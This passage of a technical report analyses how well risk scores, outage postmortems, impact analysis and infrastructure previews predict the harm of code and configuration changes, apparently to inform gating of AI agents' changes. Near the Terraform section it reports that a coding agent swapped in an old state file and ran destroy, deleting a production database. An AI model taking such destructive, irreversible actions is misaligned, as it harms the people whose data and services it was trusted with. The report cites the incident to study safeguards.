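| Best 2024 language model, riskiest 50% | 50,000 | 88.5 | 564 | 11.5 |
| 2026 example, riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 60 | 166 | 40 |

Under every rule, more than 99% of the flagged diffs cause no incident. Even at the 2026 operating point, a reviewer would look at about 167 flagged diffs for each one that causes an incident. Reviewing them can still be worthwhile, since flagged diffs are six times as likely as the average diff to cause an incident. But a high score is weak evidence that any particular diff will cause one, so it justifies a second look more than it justifies rejecting the change.

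Reviewers also struggle to stay alert through 166 false alarms, so they need to know where in the diff to look. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the blocks of code with the largest attention weights, which are numbers inside the language model that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. They tested this on diffs that had caused outages, after experts had marked the lines responsible. The top two blocks included a responsible line in 54% of the diffs and made up 26% of the changed lines on average. The reported percentages look like fractions with a denominator of 26, so the test probably covered only about 26 outages. Developers who tried the feature left 55 pieces of feedback, and 48 were negative. One problem is that code that makes a diff look safe can also have a large attention weight.

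### The low-risk end of the score

A company that lets agents land low-scoring diffs on their own needs to know how many incidents those diffs will cause. The capture rate for the riskiest 5% or 10% of diffs gives little indication of this. Adams and colleagues describe thresholds by percentile. P5 admits only the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest half. In the example, the regression leaves about 15 incidents in the lowest-scoring half, or one in roughly 3,250 diffs, which is about a third of the average rate. A company that lands thousands of these diffs every day will still have incidents regularly.

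Papers on risk scores mostly report results for the riskiest changes, which reviewers are meant to examine more closely. For example, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, studies the effect of adding a reviewer to diffs above the 95th percentile. The number of missed incidents for P50 can be calculated from the capture rate at 50%, but Abreu and colleagues don't report the data needed to calculate it for P5 or P20.

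At the 50% level, the language model captures only 1.05 times as many incidents, but this cuts the share left in the safest half by a quarter, from 15.4% to 11.5%. That is about 35 SEVs instead of 47 over three months in the 2023 test data, and about 18 instead of 25 in the second organisation. The counts are small, so chance could explain some of the difference, though both sets of data show a reduction.

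It takes a lot of data to show that a small group of diffs is nearly free of risk. The safest 5% of Abreu and colleagues' test set would contain about 9,050 diffs, which would cause 15 SEVs at the average rate. Even if they had caused none, the true rate could be as high as three divided by the number of diffs, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. That is about one in 3,000, or a fifth of the average rate. A company with a few hundred diffs a month could not establish even that upper bound within a year.

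These figures are also hard to use as grounds for waiving review, because Meta's developers normally review each other's diffs before landing them. If a reviewer noticed a dangerous line and the diff's author removed it, the landed diff went into the data as harmless. The incidents in the safest half therefore happened despite review. Landing similar diffs without review would add any incidents that reviewers had been preventing, and that number can't be determined from past data.

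### From a rank to a probability

Percentiles are enough for choosing which diffs to flag, but the expected-loss formula needs a probability, which raw scores rarely provide. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on five harmless diffs for every harmful one so that the models would see enough bad examples, but the test data had about 593 harmless diffs for every harmful one. The same correction as in the Mozilla example turns a score of 0.5, or odds of 1, into odds of 5/593. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities for the training mix, a score of 0.5 would mean about a 0.8% chance that a diff in the test data was harmful.

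Other errors remain after such a correction. Shahini and colleagues compared the scores of three defect models with actual defect rates. They grouped predictions with similar scores, measured the gap between each group's average score and the share of its commits that were defective, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. The average gap was 33 to 35 percentage points for DeepJIT, 8 to 12 for a model based on CodeBERT, and 3 to 9 for a simple regression on the number of added lines. Refitting the scores on separate data reduced the gap considerably for the two neural networks but barely changed it for the regression.

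A gap of three points may be tolerable when 8% of commits are defective, but at Meta's base rate of 0.17% it would be almost 18 times the quantity being estimated. A model that gave every diff a score of 0.17% would have almost no gap, yet it would be useless for telling risky diffs from safe ones. A company that wants to use a score in an expected-loss calculation therefore has to check both the ranking and the probabilities, especially among low-scoring diffs.

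### Prime Video's diff-only model

Meta's regression relies heavily on history, which a new codebase doesn't have. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, published in July 2026, describes an attempt at Prime Video to predict risk without it. The researchers used 28 features in three groups. The first measures the structure of the code, such as its length, nesting and number of functions. The second measures the size of the change, such as lines added and files modified. The third covers coding style violations and the type of change, such as whether it fixes a bug. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, computed the structure and size features, so the researchers didn't have to maintain a separate program for each programming language.

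They tested the features on two datasets. The first has 149 Prime Video commits that caused incidents, according to Amazon's mandatory post-incident reports, and 2,831 that didn't. The second has 22,300 commits from Apache projects, 1,115 of which introduced bugs. The best classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Averaged over both datasets, its recall was 0.83 and its F1 score was 0.81. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high.

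Only half of that average is about incidents, because the Apache labels are for bugs. On the Prime Video data, recall was 0.79, precision 0.93 and F1 0.85. The researchers then removed groups of features to see which ones mattered there:

| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| All except code structure | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| All except change size | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
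| All except style and type | 0.931 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Code structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Change size only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Style and type only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |

Leaving out the size of the change did not make the predictions worse, and predictions based on size alone were the weakest. This fits the argument that a diff's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In this data at least, the complexity of the code matters more.

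The overall figures are harder to believe. They imply that the model flagged about 127 of the 2,980 commits, or 4%, and found 79% of the ones that caused incidents. Meta's best model of 2024 flagged 5% and found 26%. Prime Video's incidents are about 30 times as frequent as Meta's, which makes high precision easier to reach but doesn't explain the high recall. With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision at Meta's base rate would be about 29%.

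The test design may explain some of the model's score. The researchers mixed old and new commits at random, which tends to inflate scores, and the model could train on other commits to the same files. Many of its features describe the structure of the code, so it may partly have learned to recognise a few troublesome files. The incident-causing commits also came from the 40 software packages with the most such commits. A plain logistic regression reached an F1 of only 0.15 on the same data, which shows that risk doesn't simply rise with complexity. The researchers recommend the method for new projects but never tested it on a project missing from the training data. They plan to run it silently alongside real deployments during live events, which would be a much better test.

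They also asked language models to judge the commits directly. Given the diff, the computed features and six labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 78% of the incident-causing commits, but only 16% of the commits it flagged had caused an incident. Much stronger models have come out since, so this result is weak evidence of what a language model could do with the same prompt in late 2026.

### What an incident score leaves out

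Diff Risk Score was first applied to code changes. Meta wrote in August 2025 that code changes cause more of its SEVs than any other category. It said configuration changes are another large category, but its models for them were at an earlier stage. A score trained on code diffs might have been little help with Cloudflare's one-value change to a global setting.

Even a perfect incident score would be missing most of the blast radius. The probability it estimates has two parts:

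**P(incident) = P(fault) × P(the fault becomes an incident)**

The second part reflects the blast radius a little, because a fault in a critical service is more likely to be serious enough to record. Once a fault is that serious, its size makes no difference to the label. To get an expected loss, a company would have to multiply the score by the average loss among incidents. Using the average loss among all faults would count the small, harmless ones twice.

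Losses from incidents vary widely. Of ING's five incident priority levels, priority 1 means critical effects across the company or several business domains, and priority 2 means a medium effect on one domain. Kapel and colleagues trained their model to predict incidents of either priority without distinguishing between them. They cite an estimate that an infrastructure failure may cost $100,000 an hour and the failure of a critical application up to $1 million. Suppose two changes each had a 1% chance of causing a one-hour failure, one of infrastructure and the other of a critical application. They could receive the same score, but the expected loss would be $1,000 for the first and up to $10,000 for the second.

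Capture rates also ignore how severe each incident is, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss the impact of SEVs. A model that flags 42 of 100 incidents but misses the one that exposed every customer's data would rank above a model that flags 30, including that one.

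## What do outage postmortems say about configuration changes?

Configuration is the set of values that software reads while it runs, such as a memory limit, a list of servers or a switch that turns a feature on, and engineers can change it without rebuilding the program. Meta first built Diff Risk Score for code, so its usefulness depends partly on how many incidents start with configuration instead. In published figures, configuration causes anywhere from very few incidents to more than any other cause, and much of the disagreement comes from how people counted.

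### The published figures

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Google's engineers fill in a standard template that separates the trigger, which is the event that set off the outage, from the root cause, which is the underlying weakness that made it possible. The table ranks triggers and root causes side by side, but entries in the same row are unrelated.

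| Trigger | Share | Root cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary push | 37% | Software | 41.35% |
| Configuration push | 31% | Development process failure | 20.23% |
| User behaviour change | 9% | Complex system behaviours | 16.90% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% | Deployment planning | 6.74% |
| Service provider change | 5% | Network failure | 2.75% |
| Performance decay | 5% | | |
| Capacity management | 5% | | |
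| Hardware | 2% | | |

Configuration pushes triggered almost as many outages as binary pushes, which release a new compiled version of a program, but configuration is not among the top five root causes. If Google had a root-cause category for configuration, its share could be no higher than the 2.75% in fifth place. The eight trigger shares add up to exactly 100%, so Google probably left rarer triggers out of the total, which would make the 31% for configuration pushes slightly too high.

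For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) searched the web for outages of 32 popular services in each month from 2009 to 2015 and read the first 30 results of each search. They found 1,247 news stories and public postmortems about 597 unplanned outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage, and they tagged it with every cause its reports stated. Configuration got 34 tags, or 10%.

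That 10% is a share of tags, and one outage could have several. The 13 known causes account for 340 tags on 242 outages, and configuration was a stated cause in 14% of those outages. For the other 355, no report gave a cause. Configuration's share of all 597 outages could therefore range from 6%, if none of those 355 involved it, to 65%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could easily be far from 10%.

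*An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual figure for Facebook, which is that misconfigurations contribute to 16% of its production incidents. The figure comes from *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Facebook engineers.

In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) read failure reports from 2020 that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud published about their own services. They sorted the causes by hand into seven classes, such as load, maintenance, code errors and configuration errors. Configuration errors were the most common cause overall. The margin was wide among outages that affected several regions, but among single-region outages, other causes, including increased load and failing machines, were similarly common. The researchers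 excluded 122 events, or 46%, because the reports gave no cause. They also left out Amazon's cloud, where only 2.1% of events had a stated cause.

An earlier study of Azure found nearly the opposite. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), Liu, Lu and colleagues examined 112 severe incidents from March to September 2018 and found only a few errors in configuration files. They plausibly credit Microsoft's tools, which catch many such mistakes before production. Faulty error handling accounted for 31% of the incidents, conflicting data formats for 21%, timing for 13% and wrong constants for 7%. But the study included only incidents whose root cause was a software bug, which were about 40% of the total. If an engineer entered a wrong value and bug-free software applied it, the incident would probably be among the 60% that they left out.

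Newer figures are scarce. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian to test whether language models can infer an incident's cause, not to count causes. Others could use the reports to count causes, but they would have to treat each company separately because Atlassian alone supplied 429 of them. Meta ranked code changes ahead of configuration changes as a cause of SEVs but gave no percentages.

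### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare's postmortems describe what happened step by step, which shows how hard it can be to assign an outage to one category. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, calls that day's outage the company's worst since 2019. It developed in four steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see descriptions of more tables. They were applying this change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time.
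2. Every five minutes, a program queried the cluster for the list of traits that Cloudflare's software uses to tell bots from people. The query did not specify which database it meant, so on the updated parts of the cluster it now returned duplicates.
3. The program put the results in a file, which Cloudflare's systems copied to every machine in the network.
4. The proxy on those machines had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the proxy's code had no way to handle that error, so it crashed.

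Customers began to see errors at 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

The gradual rollout of the permissions did not limit the damage, because each bad file went to the whole network at once. It also made the fault harder to find. While only part of the cluster had the new permissions, good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack.

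In the December outage described earlier, engineers turned off the testing tool with a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The proxy skipped the rule, as intended, and then failed when it looked for that rule's results. The new value was valid, but it made the proxy run a line of code that had never worked in that situation.

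Cloudflare knew before the second outage that its global configuration system was dangerous. It had put the system under review after the November outage and planned to make changes spread more slowly, but it had not finished the work. *Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published two weeks after the second outage, describes how new software went to employees first and then to a growing share of customers, with automatic checks at each stage. New configuration values skipped these checks and reached 90% of servers within seconds.

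### Why the figures disagree

These three accounts of the November outage are all reasonable. In his postmortem, Prince says a change to database permissions triggered it. A month later, Cloudflare attributed the outage to an automatic update to the bot detector, which it counted as a configuration change. In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare wrote that the November and December outages involved the same failure, in which code assumed its inputs would always be valid.

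The studies would probably have classified this one outage in quite different ways. The labels below are guesses based on their published categories.

| Classification | Probable label for the November outage |
|---|---|
| Google, by trigger | Configuration push |
| Google, by root cause | Software |
| Gunawi and colleagues | Configuration, plus bugs if a report used that word |
| Talluri and colleagues | Configuration or code |
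| Liu, Lu and colleagues | Error handling or data format |

For setting an agent's permissions, an outage's trigger is more useful than its root cause. A gate can stop only the change it is checking, and the weakness that turns that change into an outage may have been in the code for years. Google's June 2025 outage had the same structure, with a policy entry as the trigger and faulty code as the root cause. *Incidents*, a late-2018 review of several hundred production incidents, also classifies them by trigger. Root causes matter more for deciding what to repair afterwards.

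Sampling also affects the figures. Outages reach the news when they are large or the service is popular, while a company's own records include smaller ones. If configuration errors tend to cause larger outages, as the multi-region results of Talluri and colleagues suggest, they should be more common in public samples. Yet the news-based sample of Gunawi and colleagues has the lowest percentage, so other differences must outweigh this one. Journalists and companies often leave out the cause, and Gunawi and colleagues tagged only what the reports stated. When a report blamed "a configuration problem", they added no tag for human error or bugs, and when a report described a failed upgrade without mentioning configuration, they had no grounds to add a configuration tag.

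The studies define configuration differently, so an average of their published percentages would be meaningless. Gunawi and colleagues had a separate tag for upgrades, which they used 54 times, seven of them together with the configuration tag. Upgrades or configuration were therefore a stated cause in 81 outages, a third of those with a known cause. At Google, binary and configuration pushes together made up 68% of triggers. Gunawi and colleagues also used the configuration tag for cases in which nobody edited a setting, such as a software bug that generated a corrupt configuration and sent it to live services. Liu, Lu and colleagues classified configuration values written directly into the code as wrong constants.

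### From a share of outages to a risk per change

Even a perfectly measured share would not show how risky a configuration change is. If 31% of outages follow configuration pushes, the risk of each push depends on how many pushes there were:

**risk per change = outages triggered by that kind of change ÷ number of changes of that kind**

Google's table gives only the share of outages from each trigger. Suppose two companies each have 37 outages a year from binary pushes and 31 from configuration pushes, in line with Google's shares. The numbers of changes below are invented.

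| Company | Kind of change | Outages | Changes made | Outages per 100,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Binary push | 37 | 10,000 | 370 |
| A | Configuration push | 31 | 100,000 | 31 |
| B | Binary push | 37 | 10,000 | 370 |
| B | Configuration push | 31 | 2,000 | 1,550 |

A configuration push is about one-twelfth as likely as a binary push to trigger an outage at company A, but about four times as likely at company B. The two kinds of push are equally risky when a company makes 84 configuration pushes for every 100 binary pushes.

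Tang and colleagues reported thousands of configuration updates a day at Facebook in 2015, and Zhang and colleagues note that these significantly outpaced changes to source code. In @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer describes several sets of configuration changes per second at peak times. Even one set per second, sustained all day, would be 86,400 sets. At such volumes, nearly every configuration change must be harmless.

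The comparison can reverse again if code changes are counted by diff instead of by binary push, because a push usually contains many diffs. If each of company A's 10,000 binary pushes contains 50 diffs, then 500,000 diffs led to 37 outages, or 7.4 per 100,000 diffs. A configuration change would then be four times as likely as a diff to trigger an outage, but still only one-twelfth as likely as a binary push. A company needs the rate for the unit it gates, whether that is a diff or a binary push.

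An average over all configuration changes can be just as misleading. Suppose that 1,000 of company A's 100,000 configuration changes go through a system that applies them everywhere at once, and that these account for 21 of the 31 outages. Their outage rate is 2,100 per 100,000 changes, while the rate for the other 99,000 is about 10. The overall rate of 31 is wrong for both groups, and an agent with permission to make "configuration changes" could be making either kind.

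These rates also leave out the size of each outage. If company A's configuration outages cause, on average, more than about 12 times the loss of its binary-push outages, its configuration pushes have the higher expected loss. Larger losses would fit the finding that configuration is most clearly the leading cause among multi-region outages.

*Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015) reports that Facebook had substantially fewer incidents on Saturdays and Sundays, although traffic stayed the same. In one six-month period, only two weeks had no incidents: Christmas week and the week when employees had to write reviews of each other. Most of these incidents were too minor for users to notice. The pattern is good evidence that engineers' changes trigger many incidents, because machines fail at weekends too. But engineers make fewer changes on Saturdays, and the paper doesn't report how many, so the pattern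 can't show whether a change made on a Saturday is any safer than one made on a Tuesday.

### Why configuration keeps causing outages

Speed is the most common explanation. Companies build configuration systems so that engineers can launch a product or respond to an emergency quickly, but Maurer notes that these systems deliver a bad value just as fast. Cloudflare wanted to block new attacks within seconds, and later concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. When instant deployment isn't necessary, a staged rollout limits how far a bad value spreads.

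Configuration also gets less checking than code. Many systems store it in loosely structured text. Maurer notes that an engineer can easily misspell a field name there or enter a word where the program needs a number. A compiler would catch many such mistakes in code. The program that reads the value could check it, but developers often add the check too late. Zhang and colleagues studied 1,178 configuration-related commits in four open-source systems (HDFS, HBase, Spark and Cassandra) from June 2017 to December 2019. They found that developers had added most of the checking code only after a failure or a performance problem in production. More than half of these late checks were basic, such as whether a value was empty or out of range. When developers changed a default value, they mentioned systematic testing only 28.1% of the time.

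A check is of little use if the program can't handle a failed one. In November, Cloudflare's proxy compared the number of traits with its limit, but crashed when the check failed. Facebook's configuration system keeps the last valid values when an update is invalid and alerts an operator, which Maurer considers generally better than showing users errors. Cloudflare has since adopted the same approach.

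According to Maurer, engineers also often want to release seemingly minor changes without first trying them on a small share of users, so Facebook began to test every new configuration automatically on a few servers. Earlier tests at Meta required the engineer making a change to know which services it might break and to watch those services' metrics by hand, according to @Scale.

Automatic tests sometimes block safe changes. If the tests are independent, the chance that a safe change passes all of them is the product of its chances of passing each one. In the Meta engineer's hypothetical example, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three tests, but only a 23% chance of passing six. One of the three added tests causes most of the drop, and without it the chance is 76%. Meta finds such tests by running them on a setting that no program reads, so any failure must be a false alarm. It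 then skips the unreliable tests, at the risk of missing a real fault.

After Meta doubled the number of services with these automatic tests, the share of its large incidents triggered by configuration changes trended downward. The engineer gives no figures for the decline, and Meta was making other improvements at the time. Still, the decline supports the explanation that Liu, Lu and colleagues gave for Azure. The share of outages caused by configuration changes depends partly on a company's tools, so a share measured at one company in 2017 may be wrong for that company today, or for another.

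Tests can also miss faults because test systems differ from live ones. Gunawi and colleagues describe an Azure outage in which an operator turned on a setting for one type of storage server, although pre-release tests had covered another type. Cloudflare had a similar problem on 20 February 2026 while automating the removal of customers' internet addresses as part of an effort to make configuration safer. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a new cleanup task was supposed to request only the address blocks awaiting deletion. It sent the name of that filter without a value, so the server returned every block, and the task began to delete them all.

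The simulated data in Cloudflare's test environment did not expose the mistake. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what would happen when the task ran by itself. The task worked through the blocks gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline. Customers could restore many of these themselves, but around 300 had lost further settings and were not restored until 23:03, more than five hours after the first deletions. This outage is also hard to classify, because a software release triggered it but the damage was to configuration.

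A configuration value can also become wrong without being edited. Gunawi and colleagues mention a service that added servers and network capacity without raising the load limit in a network safety mechanism, so a limit that had been correct became too low. Reviewing only configuration edits would have missed the problem, because the dangerous change was the added capacity.

### What this means for scores based on diff size

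None of these studies relates outages to the size of the changes that triggered them, so they can't show that small changes are riskier than large ones. Cloudflare's cases are known only because they went wrong, and thousands of equally small changes cause no trouble every day.

Still, a score that relies on size would have rated the December change as very safe. The simplified logistic model used earlier gave a 99-line bug fix in three files a score of 0.38. A one-line edit to one file, with the same author and file history but no bug fix, would score 0.05. The model has no input for how the new value reaches the servers or which programs read it.

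A gate that scores submitted diffs would have missed the file that broke the network in November, because a program generated that file every five minutes and no person or agent submitted it as a diff. Only the database permissions change came from an engineer, and it did not mention bot detection. A gate would have had to check each generated file before it spread, or determine beforehand that the bot detector depended on that database.

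A company could build a separate risk score for configuration changes, trained on its own configuration incidents and adjusted to the number of configuration changes it makes. The size of a change might be useful in that score for comparing similar edits, such as two changes to the same list of servers. Without a separate score, a large share of the risk goes unscored. Meta, for example, left configuration diffs out of its trial of using risk scores to assign reviewers.

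The 10% of diffs that Meta's best model of 2024 rated riskiest included 42.3% of those that caused incidents. If a company had Google's mix of outage triggers, and its model did equally well on the code behind binary pushes but did not score configuration changes, the model would flag the cause of only roughly 23% of the outages triggered by binary and configuration pushes.

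## How can the reach of a change be worked out in advance?

Meta trained its risk scores on past incidents, so they are little help with kinds of change that have no incident history. Engineers can still estimate the reach of such a change by working out what uses the thing being changed. The methods differ for code, running services, cloud infrastructure and networks, and researchers have measured accuracy far more thoroughly for the code methods than for the others.

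### Following calls through code

Change impact analysis means predicting which other parts of a program a change will affect. A common version uses a call graph, which is a map of which functions call which:

1. A tool reads the source code and records every call.
2. It finds the function that the developer wants to change.
3. It collects the functions that call this one, then the functions that call those, and continues until it finds no more.

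*A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) measured how well call graphs predict the impact of changes in ten Java programs. The researchers planted 17,000 small errors, used call graphs to predict which tests would fail, and then ran the tests. Their basic graph records only the calls written in the code. A richer graph also covers inheritance, where a call to a general type of object may run code that belongs to one of its subtypes. The table gives their results for errors in comparisons, such as "<" in place of "<=". As with defects, low precision means many false alarms and low recall means many misses.

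| Program | Basic graph: precision | Basic graph: recall | With inheritance: precision | With inheritance: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gson | 43% | 58% | 17% | 94% |
| Jodatime | 76% | 54% | 41% | 93% |
| Lang | 67% | 94% | 64% | 97% |
| Collections | 82% | 39% | 62% | 44% |

Musco and colleagues concluded that the basic graph offers the best compromise between precision and recall. That compromise suits a developer who wants to know which tests to run first. The richer graph is probably better for deciding whether an agent may act alone, since overlooking an affected part usually does more harm than checking an unaffected one. But about five in six of the tests the richer graph flagged for Gson passed anyway, and a gate with that many false alarms may send nearly everything to a person.

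Even the richest graph in the paper, which also tracks shared variables, found only 47% of the failing tests in Collections. One cause of missed tests is reflection, where a program picks a function by name while it runs. In one of the paper's examples, a function calls a multiplication function through reflection. The graph has no link between the two, so the tool misses the effect of changing the multiplication function.

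The method is fast. Musco and colleagues' tool built each graph in at most 11 seconds and made each prediction in a fraction of a second. *Blast Radius for Agent-Assisted Development on Kubernetes* (Shaaf, 2026) describes rgctl, a tool that does the same for coding agents. It indexes the 181,000 functions of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, in about 13 seconds. An agent can then look up everything upstream of a function in about a second, instead of searching the files and possibly finding only the direct callers.

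The tool also gives each function a score out of 100:

score = min(25 × direct callers, 40) + min(0.05 × all upstream functions, 60)

Direct callers can add at most 40 points to the score, and two are enough to reach that limit. A function with two direct callers and 20 upstream functions therefore scores 41, while one with 40 direct callers and 150 upstream functions scores 47.5. Each upstream function counts equally, whether it prints a help message or deletes a disk. The list of callers is more useful than the score, which measures only reach and can differ little between functions with very different reach.

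In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) attempted the harder task of predicting what else developers would have to edit because of a change. They hand-labelled 263 bug-fixing commits from 22 Java projects. Listing the code directly connected to each change gave a precision of 15.8% and a recall of 23.5%. They then passed that list to three language-model agents. One gathered evidence on each item, another removed or added items, and the last formatted the result. Precision rose to 32.9% and recall to 33.8%, so the system still missed about two-thirds of the consequences.

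These percentages are lower than Musco and colleagues' partly because the task is different. Stengg and colleagues count a predicted caller as a false alarm if the change affects it but it needs no edit. The task is also difficult for people. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 commits, their lists of affected code overlapped by only 51% on average. However, the test left out commits in which no edit was a consequence of another, where every prediction would have been a false alarm.

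The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026, so a newer model might do better. Starting from the connected code seems to help. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025), the same group had earlier asked GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini directly which items a change would affect. The median F1 score was zero, meaning that in at least half of the cases the models named no affected item correctly.

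### Maps of running services

A call graph usually covers only one program, but a large company runs hundreds of programs that call each other over a network. *Managing Service Dependency for Cloud Reliability* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Huawei Cloud maps these services. Tracing software follows requests between services and records which ones call each other. Configuration files show which components make up a service and which machines they run on. Engineers have to report by hand what a service needs during installation, because it may never use those things again once it is running.

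The map also records how strong each dependency is. If two services tend to slow down or fail together, the system rates the link between them as strong, and engineers then adjust the rating. Strength matters for blast radius because a shop can keep selling when its recommendation service fails, but not when its payment service does. Huawei's engineers used the map to remove more than ten unnecessary dependencies, and Yang and colleagues report that it cut recovery times by over 60%. They don't report how many real dependencies the map lacks. Tracing records only calls that happen, so the map may lack a backup route that services use once a year.

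A company can join such a map to its records of past changes and incidents, which show where faults have spread. But change tickets often don't identify the affected service. *FIXME* (Hwang, Shwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes an IBM system that searches the ticket's text for the name of a software image, the packaged program that a server runs. If it finds none, it looks for an image's version tag, and then for similar earlier tickets already matched to an image. It then links the ticket to the image's place on the map and to any alerts that followed. IBM built the system to diagnose faults, but the same records can help estimate the risk of a change before it is deployed.

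*SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Royal Bank of Canada built to work out the reach of a change in advance. The model combines 28 features of a change request, including how many applications depend on the one being changed, how critical it is and how many incidents it has had. For one feature, a text search finds the 100 most similar earlier requests, and the system adds up points for those that caused incidents, with more points for closer matches and worse incidents.

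In a test on 203 requests, the model flagged 22 of the 35 that had caused major incidents, or 63%. The bank's existing questionnaire, which the person requesting the change fills in, catches about 20%. Of the 40 requests that the model flagged, 55% had caused a major incident. Reach, measured as the number of dependent applications, was useful to the model but far from sufficient. It contributed 4.8% of the model's total improvement in fit, compared with 15.3% for whether the request was a "standard" change.

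The model may not do as well in daily use. The test had only 35 incidents, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 77%. Arulpragasam and colleagues restricted the text search to earlier requests, but they describe no such restriction for the incident counts, which may therefore include the incident the model is supposed to predict. Major incidents are also much rarer in daily use than in the test. The bank had about 183 in five and a half years, or 33 a year. If it handled 100,000 requests a year and the false alarm rate stayed at 11%, the model would flag about 10,700 harmless requests to catch 21 harmful ones. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the test's harmless group included requests that had caused minor incidents.

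### Previews of infrastructure changes

Many companies describe their servers, databases and networks in text files, and a tool then creates what the files describe. One such tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform prepares a preview by reading the current state of everything it manages, comparing this with the files, and listing the actions that would make the two match. Amazon's CloudFormation has a similar feature, the change set, which lists what an update would add, modify or delete, according to AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*.

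A preview can reveal that a tiny edit has a large effect. AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources* describes an update that includes a new port setting for a database, in which CloudFormation replaces the whole database. A reviewer who saw only the diff might approve the update as a change to one number, but the change set would show the replacement.

The preview does not list what else relies on the database. AWS tells engineers to check for themselves that their applications will use the new port and can handle the interruption. It also warns that an update can fail after a successful preview. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a valid template that fails because it names an outdated machine image, a fault that checks on the text alone can miss.

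A preview can also go out of date if another person or agent changes the system after a reviewer has read the plan. The result may then differ from what the reviewer approved, so HashiCorp recommends checking the final plan again before applying it. Terraform can also save a plan to a file and apply it later, which suits agents well because a person or a gate can approve a specific list of actions.

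All this depends on the tool's record of what exists. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding agent Claude Code deleted the live system behind engineer Alexey Grigorev's online courses, including a database with years of data, while he was using it to update a website. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev explains that the agent had unpacked an old archive and replaced Terraform's current state file with an older one. He thought the agent was removing only newly created duplicates, so he let it run Terraform's destroy command.

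HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* explains that this command removes everything in the state file and nothing else. A preview would therefore have listed the production database, and a rule blocking any plan that deletes a database could have prevented the loss. The danger was not apparent from the task description, which was to clean up duplicates.

### Simulating a network before changing it

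A service map is less useful for changes to the network itself, because one router's settings can alter the path of traffic between services unrelated to that router. Network engineers can instead use a program to calculate what the new configuration would do. The program reads the proposed settings of every router and firewall, works out which routes the routers would choose, and traces where each type of traffic would end up. It then checks the results against rules such as "the shop can reach the payment servers" and "guests on the office wifi cannot reach the payment servers". A simulation tests selected traffic and failures, while a formal check covers every case that its model can represent.

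Comparing the results before and after a change shows its reach as a list of connections that would appear or disappear. The list is only as accurate as the model, which may not reproduce a bug in a router's software. Bilal and colleagues emphasise that a change with a safe end result can still cause problems while it is being applied. Suppose that router B sends traffic through router A, and an agent wants to reverse this so that A sends traffic through B. Both arrangements work, but if the agent updates A first, each router sends the traffic to the other until B is updated too.

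Bilal and colleagues recommend using such checks as gates that an agent cannot bypass. They also note that a check's good record in ordinary networks doesn't show that a language-model agent has used it successfully.

### A worked example with six services

Suppose an online shop runs six services. Pricing calculates what each item costs, including tax. Catalogue and Checkout both get prices from Pricing. Reporting uses data from Catalogue, and Invoicing emails a bill for every order that Checkout accepts. Checkout also uses Login to identify the customer. An agent proposes to change the tax rate in Pricing, and the shop wants to know how much harm a wrong rate would do.

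Following the dependencies backwards from Pricing leads to Catalogue and Checkout, and then to Reporting and Invoicing. It does not lead to Login, because Checkout depends on Login, not the other way round. The table multiplies an invented importance score for each service by a recovery factor, which is 1 if the shop can repair the damage quickly and higher if it can't.

| Service | Importance | What recovery would take | Recovery factor | Harm |
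|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 10 | Restore the old rate | 1 | 10 |
| Catalogue | 20 | Reload the prices | 1 | 20 |
| Checkout | 40 | Refund or charge customers the difference | 2 | 80 |
| Reporting | 5 | Run the reports again | 1 | 5 |
| Invoicing | 15 | Correct bills that customers already have | 4 | 60 |
| Login | 30 | Nothing, as the change does not reach it | – | 0 |
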